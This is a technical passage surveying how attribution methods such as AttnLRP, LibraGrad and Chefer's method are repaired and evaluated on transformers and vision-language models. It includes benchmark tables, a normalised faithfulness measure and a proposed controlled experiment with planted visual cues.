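Ali and colleagues fix the backward pass by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. Programmers only need to stop the gradient in these two places and then run ordinary gradient times input. The model's output stays the same.

In the layer normalisation example, the divisor is now fixed at 1, so $y_1 = (x_1 - x_2)/2$. The slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, and the contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to the score of 1. In the attention example, the first patch gets $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, which is again the whole score. The text token gets nothing, although it affected where the attention went. The empty patch with the saturated softmax now gets exactly zero, so the repair makes that case slightly worse.

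Ali and colleagues tested the explanations with a version of the insertion score (higher is better). IMDB and SST-2 are collections of film reviews. The MNIST model received each digit as a graph of small image regions.

| Area under the curve | IMDB | SST-2 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.324 |
| Chefer's method, ICCV version | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 |
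| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| Divisor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Holding the divisor constant accounts for most of the improvement, while holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowers the score on IMDB. Plain gradient times input does well on the digits even though its totals are nearly anticorrelated with the output, so the ranking can be good even when the total is wrong. Chefer's method does little better than a random order on the digits. None of the three models has a connector, and only one works with images.

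### AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. They kept the constant divisor but wrote new rules for attention. When a layer multiplies an attention weight by a content, each of the two factors gets half of the product's relevance. For the softmax, the raw score $q_i$ receives

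$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i\sum_j R(p_j)\Big).$$

In the example with the score of 1.5, the first patch's content and its attention weight each get 0.75. The softmax rule passes $1.1 \times (0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.75)$, or about 0.21, to the raw score, which the query and key share. The remaining 0.54 goes to a bias term that belongs to no input. The rule uses the softmax's ordinary slopes, so it too gives almost nothing to a patch whose attention is saturated.

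AttnLRP therefore loses part of the total relevance by design. *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were held constant. On the image classifier ViT-B, though, AttnLRP's rule located objects better, so retaining more relevance evidently does not guarantee a better heatmap.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with older methods on four models. For ViT-B-16 and LLaMa 2, they removed parts of the input, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL, they counted how often the highest-ranked token belonged to the marked answer in SQuAD. Higher is better in every column.

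| | ViT-B-16, pictures | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Chefer's method, ICCV version | 2.60 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Constant weights and divisor | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
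| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AtMan beat every gradient method on MAGMA, but on ViT-B-16 it does worse than plain gradient times input, and Chefer's method scores almost four times as high. The reversal may come from the scoring, since the MAGMA test measured localisation and the ViT-B-16 test measures faithfulness. Still, the results show that AtMan doesn't always beat gradient methods.

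The last two columns compare Flan-T5-XL, whose text encoder and decoder are connected by cross-attention, with Mixtral, which has a single stack of self-attention layers. If cross-attention damaged gradients, the gradient methods should do worse on Flan-T5-XL. Gradient times input and Chefer's method do slightly better on it than on Mixtral, and Grad-CAM does about the same on both. But integrated gradients drops from 0.68 on Mixtral to 0.10 on Flan-T5-XL, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, drops from 0.47 to 0.05. These two methods use gradients at altered inputs, while the other three use the gradient at the original input. The two models also differ in many other ways, and neither processes images.

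Much of AttnLRP's advantage on images comes from reducing gradient noise in the linear layers, not from how it handles attention. In deep networks, gradients become noisy as they pass through many layers. Achtibat and colleagues saw this clearly in vision transformers but not in language models, so they used a noise-reducing rule for the linear layers of ViT-B-16. Adding the same rule to the method with constant weights raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Such noise may also be one reason why pixel gradients, which pass through the whole image encoder, led to worse crops for LLaVA-1.5 than gradient-weighted attention did.

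### LibraGrad prunes and scales the backward paths

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) generalised the repair to work with any gradient method. It starts from a product of two branches that both depend on the input. If the branches are $2x$ and $3x$, the output at $x = 1$ is 6 but the slope is 12, so gradient times input gives a total attribution of twice the output. If one branch is divided by the other instead, the total attribution is zero.

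LibraGrad corrects this in two ways. If both branches conserve relevance on their own, it multiplies each branch's gradient by one half. If one doesn't, it sets that branch's gradient to zero and sends everything through the other. For attention and layer normalisation, the second way gives the same constants that Ali and colleagues use. LibraGrad also prunes the gate in smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiply their input by a factor that depends on that input. It halves the gradients in SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two branches together.

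Mehri and colleagues tested seven large image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One test removed the parts of each picture ranked highest in the heatmap and measured how quickly classification got worse. The other compared the heatmap with the outline of the object. The table gives averages over the models, and higher scores are better in both tests.

| | Removal, before → after | Object outline, before → after |
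|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 → 45.1 | 39.9 → 54.8 |
| Chefer's method, ICCV version | 48.7 → 51.5 | 56.4 → 64.0 |
| Grad-CAM, summed over layers | 39.8 → 46.7 | 49.0 → 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 → 64.2 | 43.4 → 67.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |

FullGrad+ sums gradient times input at every layer and the bias contributions. Before the repair, gradient times input is only 1.6 points better than random at finding the object. Similarly, the gradient heatmaps on MAGMA barely beat a blank map. Chefer's method gains less from the repair on the removal test, probably because it uses gradients only at the attention maps and starts from a better score.

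Integrated gradients should produce attributions that add up to the correct total in any network, but with 50 steps their sum missed the model's output by 6.2 on average. The average error was 8.3 for gradient times input and 0.0 for the repaired FullGrad. Mehri and colleagues attribute the error in integrated gradients to numerical instability, which could partly explain the method's inconsistent results on multimodal models.

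Mehri and colleagues switched off individual repairs on one model, EVA2-S. FullGrad+ had a removal score of 71.7 with all the repairs and 48.0 with none. It scored 65.2 without the attention repair, 49.9 without the layer normalisation repair, and 61.2 with both of those off. Repairing attention but not layer normalisation therefore made the result worse, as it had on IMDB. The two errors may partly offset each other, since one shrinks the total and the other often inflates it. However, repairing attention alone did help on the object outlines. LibraGrad also improved heatmaps on MLP-Mixer, which has layer normalisation but no attention.

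The paper says that LibraGrad improves gradient methods universally, which is slightly too strong, because it lowered Grad-CAM's outline score on DeiT3-H from 60.3 to 46.7. The paper's AttnLRP results also conflict with those of Achtibat and colleagues, who found AttnLRP far ahead of Chefer's method. In LibraGrad's tests on ViT-B, AttnLRP had the lower removal score, 40.6 against 53.4. The strength setting of the noise-reducing rule could explain the difference, because Achtibat and colleagues describe it as crucial for vision transformers.

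Two of the models, CLIP-H and SigLIP-L, began as vision-language encoders, but Mehri and colleagues tested versions fine-tuned to classify images. The outline score of FullGrad+ rose from 38.5, about the same as random, to 71.5 on CLIP-H, and from 37.7 to 51.7 on SigLIP-L. Mehri and colleagues also show heatmaps for text prompts, such as "spoons and forks", on another CLIP model, but they don't score them. The results cover the kind of encoder that many image-text models use, but not models that generate answers.

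### Bright spots on the background

A heatmap can also show heat away from the object because some uninformative patches, called attention sinks, attract heavy attention, as in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Another possible source is the unusually large tokens in vision transformers, which may store a summary of the picture. The heat at the edges of MAGMA's pictures may have a similar origin.

Whether an attention sink appears in a heatmap depends on the method and on the content the token sends. A map of raw attention always highlights the sink. Chefer's method multiplies the attention weight by its gradient, which depends on that content. If a sink takes 60 per cent of the attention but sends a vector of zeros, the gradient is zero and the method doesn't highlight it. If the sink sends a summary of the picture that the answer relies on, the method does highlight it, and the highlight is faithful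 even though there is nothing to see at that spot in the picture.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten image-text models, including LLaVA-1.5, to name the main object in a photograph. They replaced many combinations of the image information that reached the text with average values to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer. Some of the tokens on the object and a few background tokens contributed, but many tokens with high attention did not.

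Some developers train vision transformers with extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can take over the storage role. This should remove some bright spots and make the map easier to interpret, but it would not correct the totals in layer normalisation or attention. Kim and colleagues didn't compare models with and without registers. When Neo and colleagues removed the unusually large tokens from LLaVA-1.5, the answers barely changed, but they didn't measure the effect on heatmaps.

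### Which repairs carry over to connectors

MAGMA's adapters consist of two linear layers, a ReLU and a residual connection. A ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero, so gradient times input conserves relevance through it, and through the whole adapter if biases are ignored. In the earlier example of an adapter that flips the sign of a gradient, the individual contributions were misleading but still added up to the score of 0.98. The conservation failures come from the layer normalisation and attention in GPT-J, the language model around the adapter.

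A projector is just as simple. If it has a GELU between its layers, LibraGrad's rule applies, although omitting it on EVA2-S lowered the removal score by only 0.1 points. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early relevance propagation for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped redistribution through the feed-forward layers. With a ReLU adapter, skipping that step makes no difference, because the ordinary gradient already gives the same result as the special rule.

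Ali and colleagues wrote their equations for two separate sets of tokens, so they already cover cross-attention. When the attention weights are held constant, all the relevance that enters the attention goes to the image tokens, which supply the content, and none goes to the text tokens, which supply the queries. Flamingo's gate, $\tanh(g)$, is a fixed number after training, so it needs no separate rule. For example, if a text value of 1 and a gated image contribution of 0.5 add up to a relevance of 1.5, the image gets 0.5.

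In a Q-Former, some relevance flows back through the residual connections to the learned query vectors rather than to the image patches, so the patch relevances add up to less than the score. This shortfall is correct, because the query vectors did contribute to the score, but rescaling each heatmap to a fixed total hides it.

Programmers may not have to rewrite these rules for every connector. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs relevance propagation on the graph of elementary operations that automatic differentiation software records. Each operation distributes relevance to its inputs only after receiving it from everything that used its output. A connector built from additions, multiplications and softmaxes needs rules only for those operations.

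### Relevance propagation in recent image-text models

AttnLRP has already done well on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with a projector. *Tracing the Evidence* also tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, using MMStar questions and removing or restoring image tokens in order of relevance. Of seven existing methods, AttnLRP had the best insertion score (0.563) and the best deletion score (0.384), compared with 0.539 and 0.439 for Rollout. The paper's own method did better, with 0.600 and 0.352.

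*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to change a model's answers. Allouche and Keshet found that text tokens received most of the relevance and that the image's share was spread thinly across it, especially when the model answered wrongly. At each step of the answer, they therefore adjust the language model's keys and values to shift relevance toward the image tokens, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

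On POPE, this raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. The improvement shows that the relevance scores respond to something that matters for the answer, but not that each patch has the right score, because the program increases the relevance of all image tokens together.

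Allouche and Keshet propagate relevance back through the language model only as far as the image tokens, and *Tracing the Evidence* scores the image tokens at the same place. Neither work passes relevance back through the connector or the image encoder. These scores are enough to colour the image patches on a model with a projector, but Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the models Allouche and Keshet tested, has a resampler, so its scores need a further step. On that model, the share of captions with a missing object fell only from 46 to 44.5 per cent. The resampler may partly explain why the gain was smaller than on LLaVA-1.5, but the two models also differ in their language models and training data.

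## What a difference between architectures shows about a method

Allouche and Keshet's smaller gain on Qwen-VL-Chat illustrates a general difficulty. An explanation method can score lower on model B than on model A for four reasons, and a different observation would confirm each.

| Why the method scores lower on B | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The method's assumptions fail on B | Covering patches reveals the evidence on B, the method misses it, and correcting the assumption restores the score |
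| B uses the picture differently | The maps from all methods change in the same way, including maps made by covering patches |
| The scores aren't comparable | The scores of a random map and of the best known map shift too, and the method keeps its place between them |
| The programs differ | The gap changes when the same code runs on both models |

Chefer's method with all layers on Qwen2.5-VL is a likely example of the first reason, Cambrian's broad heatmaps of the second, the jump in recall from MAGMA to BLIP of the third, and the two sets of cropping results on InstructBLIP of the fourth.

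### A perfect heatmap with a worse score

Suppose a picture has four patches and only one holds the evidence. Model A's confidence is 0.9 with that patch and 0.1 without it. Model B can partly predict the answer from the question, so its confidence falls only to 0.5 without the patch. For both models, a heatmap ranks that patch second.

| Deletion score (lower is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
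| Decisive patch ranked first | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Decisive patch ranked second | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Average over random orders | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The heatmap is equally good on both models, yet its score is 0.25 worse on B. Even a perfect heatmap on B scores worse than the flawed one on A. A fairer measure places the method's score $s$ between the score $r$ of a random map and the score $b$ of the best known map on the same model:

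$$q = \frac{s - r}{b - r}.$$

A random map gets 0 and the best known map gets 1. Here $q$ is one third on both models.

Rescaling the confidence, as Xing and colleagues did, would also correct this example. But neither correction helps if a model uses all four patches equally, because $b$ then equals $r$ and $q$ is undefined.

The random map also needs the same grid and about the same smoothness as the real one. Removing scattered patches leaves most objects recognisable, while removing the same number in one block can hide an object completely.

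### The correction applied to three models

Ky and colleagues ran eight methods and a random map on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and a small InternVL model (version 3.5 according to the main text, version 2 according to the list of checkpoints). Their score measures how much the highlighted patches and the highlighted words matter together, beyond what each contributes alone. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 with everything visible, 0.2 without the patches, 0.3 without the words and 0.1 without either. The joint effect is

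$$0.1 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.5.$$

If the model ignored the picture, the four values might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the joint effect would be zero. The final score averages the joint effect over different amounts removed and restored.

The table shows results on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE. The percentages are values of $q$, using the map from the best of the eight methods on each model as the best known map.

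| RePOPE | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.126 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.029 (50%) | 0.079 (100%) | 0.142 (31%) |
| Gradient times input | 0.028 (43%) | 0.062 (29%) | 0.158 (62%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.023 (7%) | 0.071 (67%) | 0.162 (69%) |
| AttnLRP | 0.032 (71%) | 0.077 (92%) | 0.178 (100%) |
| Rollout | 0.036 (100%) | 0.058 (13%) | 0.177 (98%) |

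A random map on InternVL scores three and a half times as high as the best method on LLaVA-1.5, so raw scores can't be used to compare how easy the two models are to explain. Grad-CAM's raw score is five times as high on InternVL as on LLaVA-1.5, but it covers a smaller percentage of the gap between the random map's score and the best map's. The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 are rough, because a rounding error of 0.001 shifts them by about 7 points.

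Ky and colleagues separated the methods from the models with a statistical model of the form

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{method}} + u_{\text{question}} + v_{\text{model}} + w_{\text{dataset}} + \text{error}.$$

The term $v_{\text{model}}$ absorbs the generally higher scores on InternVL. This is a sound way to rank methods overall, and AttnLRP came first with an advantage of 0.029 over the random map. But the formula gives each method the same advantage on every model. For integrated gradients on RePOPE, the estimate is 0.017, while the actual advantages in the table are 0.001, 0.016 and 0.036. Testing whether an architecture harms a particular method requires another term for each combination of method and model.

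They also argue that deletion scores can fail completely. For one question about whether a picture contained a tennis racket, they used a human-drawn box as the heatmap, and removing its contents hardly lowered the model's confidence. The ranking of methods by image removal and insertion also had no correlation with their ranking by the same test on text ($-0.06$). This disagreement is weaker evidence than the tennis racket example, since a method may be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words.

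### When the best known map is poor

The measure $q$ also depends on how good the best known map is. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a greedy search like EAGLE's can miss regions that matter only in combination. The paper's method samples many fixed-size sets of regions, keeps those that best preserve the answer, and samples more like them. In one example, starting the greedy search from the resulting set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

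If a random map scored 0.50 on that picture and a gradient method scored 0.70, the gradient method's $q$ would fall from 74 to 51 per cent, although its heatmap hadn't changed. The new map may not be the best possible either, because the program returns only the best set it tried.

On a coarse grid, a program can find the exact best order for revealing regions by testing every possible set of regions once, because the insertion score depends only on which regions are visible at each step. Twelve regions need $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ runs. EAGLE needs about half as many for 64 regions, but it doesn't guarantee the best order. With only twelve regions, each one is too large to isolate a small detail.

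### Different computations with the same name

A comparison within one model still fails if two laboratories implement the same method differently. Wall and colleagues searched more than 550 papers and examined the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Most of the 175 didn't fully explain, in either equations or code, how they had adapted the method.

Researchers can compute the heatmap from a transformer layer's normalised tokens before attention, its attention map, the output of each attention head, or the tokens at several points in and after the feed-forward layer. They must also decide whether to average the heads and what to do with the classification token. Wall and colleagues don't recommend one choice, but they show that each produces a mathematically different heatmap.

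The choice of where to apply Grad-CAM can determine whether it produces a heatmap at all. If a classifier uses only the classification token for its answer, the patch tokens can no longer affect that answer after the attention step in the last layer, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM on the layer's output then gives a blank map, while Grad-CAM on the tokens before attention may give a useful one. The same is true of the image tokens in the last layer of a language model.

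How a program combines features and gradients also affects the heatmap. Suppose a feature has values of 1 and 3 on two patches, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.4. Original Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 0.1, which gives the patches scores of 0.1 and 0.3. A program that multiplies each value by its own gradient and drops negative products gives them 0.6 and 0, so the first patch is now the hottest instead of the second.

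*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) describes a variant of Chefer's method that takes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and keeps the positive values. Chefer and colleagues use the gradient of the answer's score, which has the opposite sign because the loss rises when the answer becomes less likely. If this description is literal, the variant keeps the attention weights that make the answer less likely.

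Ky and colleagues also left out AttnLRP's noise-reducing rule in the image encoders because it produced invalid numbers, computed integrated gradients with only 5 steps, and used the seventh layer for Grad-CAM. These choices could lower the scores even if the methods are sound in theory.

Ky and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL also look suspicious. When they perturbed only the picture, the insertion score minus the deletion score stayed between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method on all three datasets, so all eight methods did about as well as the random map. Yet Gong and colleagues found large differences between methods on the same three-billion-parameter model, although with captions instead of short answers. Scores this close to zero could arise if the program blurred different patches from the ones the heatmap ranked. Ky and colleagues report no such error, but until someone rules it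 out, the Qwen2.5-VL column in the table above is less reliable than the other two.

### Chefer's method on Qwen3-VL

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares methods within single models, includes random controls, and introduces a heatmap that needs only the model's output probabilities. The method divides the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one row or column at a time, and asks whether the object is in it. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A map of 64 cells takes 16 runs, whereas covering each cell in turn takes 65.

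The paper tests maps in two ways. In the agreement test, the model outputs a point to locate the object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the eight of the 64 cells that the map ranks highest and counts how many correct answers change.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Agreement, RefCOCOg | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
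|---|---|---|---|
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Chefer's method | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Map from bands | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |

If the band map counts as the best known map, Chefer's method achieves 63 per cent of the possible improvement over a random region on TextVQA and 70 per cent on GQA. It also changes far more answers than plain attention, so its heatmap contains real information about this model. On GQA it comes close to covering cells, a method that uses no gradients.

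The deletion test is more relevant than the agreement test, because a model can point at the shirt and still take the colour from the car. The agreement test also favours the band map, which comes from direct questions about where the object is.

Two controls tested whether the band map depends on the picture. With a blank picture, agreement was exactly 0.5, and with a picture from another example it was 0.475. On three other models, the band map changed 46 to 51 per cent of answers, but it beat covering cells by less than 1 point on each. When two objects match the question, the map also wrongly highlights the empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column. For example, if the objects are in row 1, column 1 and row 5, column 6, it also highlights row 1, column 6 and row 5, column 1.

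*AnswerMap* cites a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, for the finding that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. An average over many pictures can hide this variation. Often, no single region with high attention is necessary. If this happens more often on one model than on another, their deletion scores will differ even when the heatmaps are equally good.

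### Randomising the weights

Some tests of an explanation method need only one model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't show what the network has learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, still outlined the object.

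Passing this test doesn't prove much. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass it easily. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged. A patch with large activations will probably still matter in the randomised network, so a faithful heatmap needn't change completely.

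A test on an image-text model could randomise only the adapters and keep the word being explained the same. If the heatmap didn't change, it would not depend on what the adapters had learned.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that several relevance rules ignore the later layers. These rules pass on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each unit passes 0.7 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 0.3 to that unit's neighbour. Starting from relevance $(1, 0)$ for one answer, one layer gives $(0.7, 0.3)$, two give $(0.58, 0.42)$ and five give $(0.505, 0.495)$. Starting from $(0, 1)$ for the opposite answer, five layers give $(0.495, 0.505)$, so the two heatmaps are almost identical.

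The proof doesn't cover rules that also pass on negative contributions. AttnLRP's noise-reducing rule for image encoders falls between those rules and the ones the proof covers, because it favours positive contributions more as its strength increases. Chefer's ICCV rules also multiply tables without negative numbers, but those tables contain gradients that depend on the later layers and on the chosen answer. Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues all worked with image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to models with connectors.

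### Planting the evidence

Randomisation can't show whether a heatmap highlights the right patch. To test this, researchers need to know in advance which part of the picture the model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, reassigned image labels and altered the images so that only the alterations predicted the labels. A model with high accuracy must then be using the alterations, so scoring how well the heatmap localises them measures faithfulness directly.

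In *CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) applied a related idea to questions about computer-generated scenes. The program that draws each scene can also automatically mark the objects a question concerns as the correct region. They tested a relation network, which combines a small convolutional network for the picture with a recurrent network for the question. It has no pretrained language model and none of the connectors in LLaVA or BLIP-2. The marked region is also less certain than a planted cue, because a model may answer correctly through a shortcut involving other objects.

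A planted cue can also mislead if its absence carries information. If a red dot means "yes" and no dot means "no", the evidence for "no" is spread over the whole picture and has no correct location. Every picture should therefore contain a cue, and only the cue's type should determine the answer.

### One encoder, one language model, four connectors

A controlled experiment would use one frozen image encoder and one frozen language model. Researchers would train four versions: one with a projector, one with the same projector and adapters in the language model, one with gated cross-attention and one with a Q-Former. All four would receive the same 24-by-24 grid of patches. Researchers would train them to equal accuracy and repeat the training several times from different random starting weights, since two models with the same design can also differ by chance.

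Each photograph would contain a small circle, square, triangle or star at a random position, and the question would ask which symbol it was. The rest of the photograph would give no clue to the answer. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, so a model with 95 per cent accuracy would have to use the symbol in almost every photograph.

The researchers would run gradient times input, integrated gradients, Chefer's method and AttnLRP on every version, along with AtMan and a program that covers patches. Each backward pass would stop at the encoder's output, the last point that all four versions share. If the encoder moved the symbol's content to other tokens, it would do so in the same way in all four.

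Covering a patch can also lower confidence just because the picture looks strange. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) controls for a similar problem with attention heads. It blocks a group of heads from attending to the picture, once with a picture that shows the right answer and once with an unrelated picture, and subtracts the second drop in probability from the first. The difference was 0.125 for the heads of interest and at most 0.025 for controls such as large random groups. For a similar control in the planted experiment, the program could cover the same position in a copy of the photograph where the symbol is somewhere else.

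Suppose that, with the projector alone, gradient times input hits the symbol in 60 per cent of pictures and covering patches hits it in 95 per cent. If adding adapters lowers gradient times input to 35 per cent while covering patches stays at 95, Deiseroth and colleagues' suspicion is right. If AttnLRP also stays at its earlier level, the gradients are still usable and the fault is in how gradient times input uses them. With 1,000 pictures per version, differences under about 4 points could be due to chance.

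A second set of pictures could contain two identical symbols, to show how each method treats redundant evidence. Ordinary photographs would still be necessary, because a symbol with sharp edges may be easier to trace than a facial expression or a relation between two objects. Every heatmap for these photographs could be compared with the exact best order of twelve regions.

Yao and colleagues' models come closest to this design because they differ only in the connector. Huang and colleagues' pair, one with cross-attention and one without, is similarly close. Scoring the heatmaps from either set of models against random maps and the best known maps would answer part of the question, even without a planted cue.
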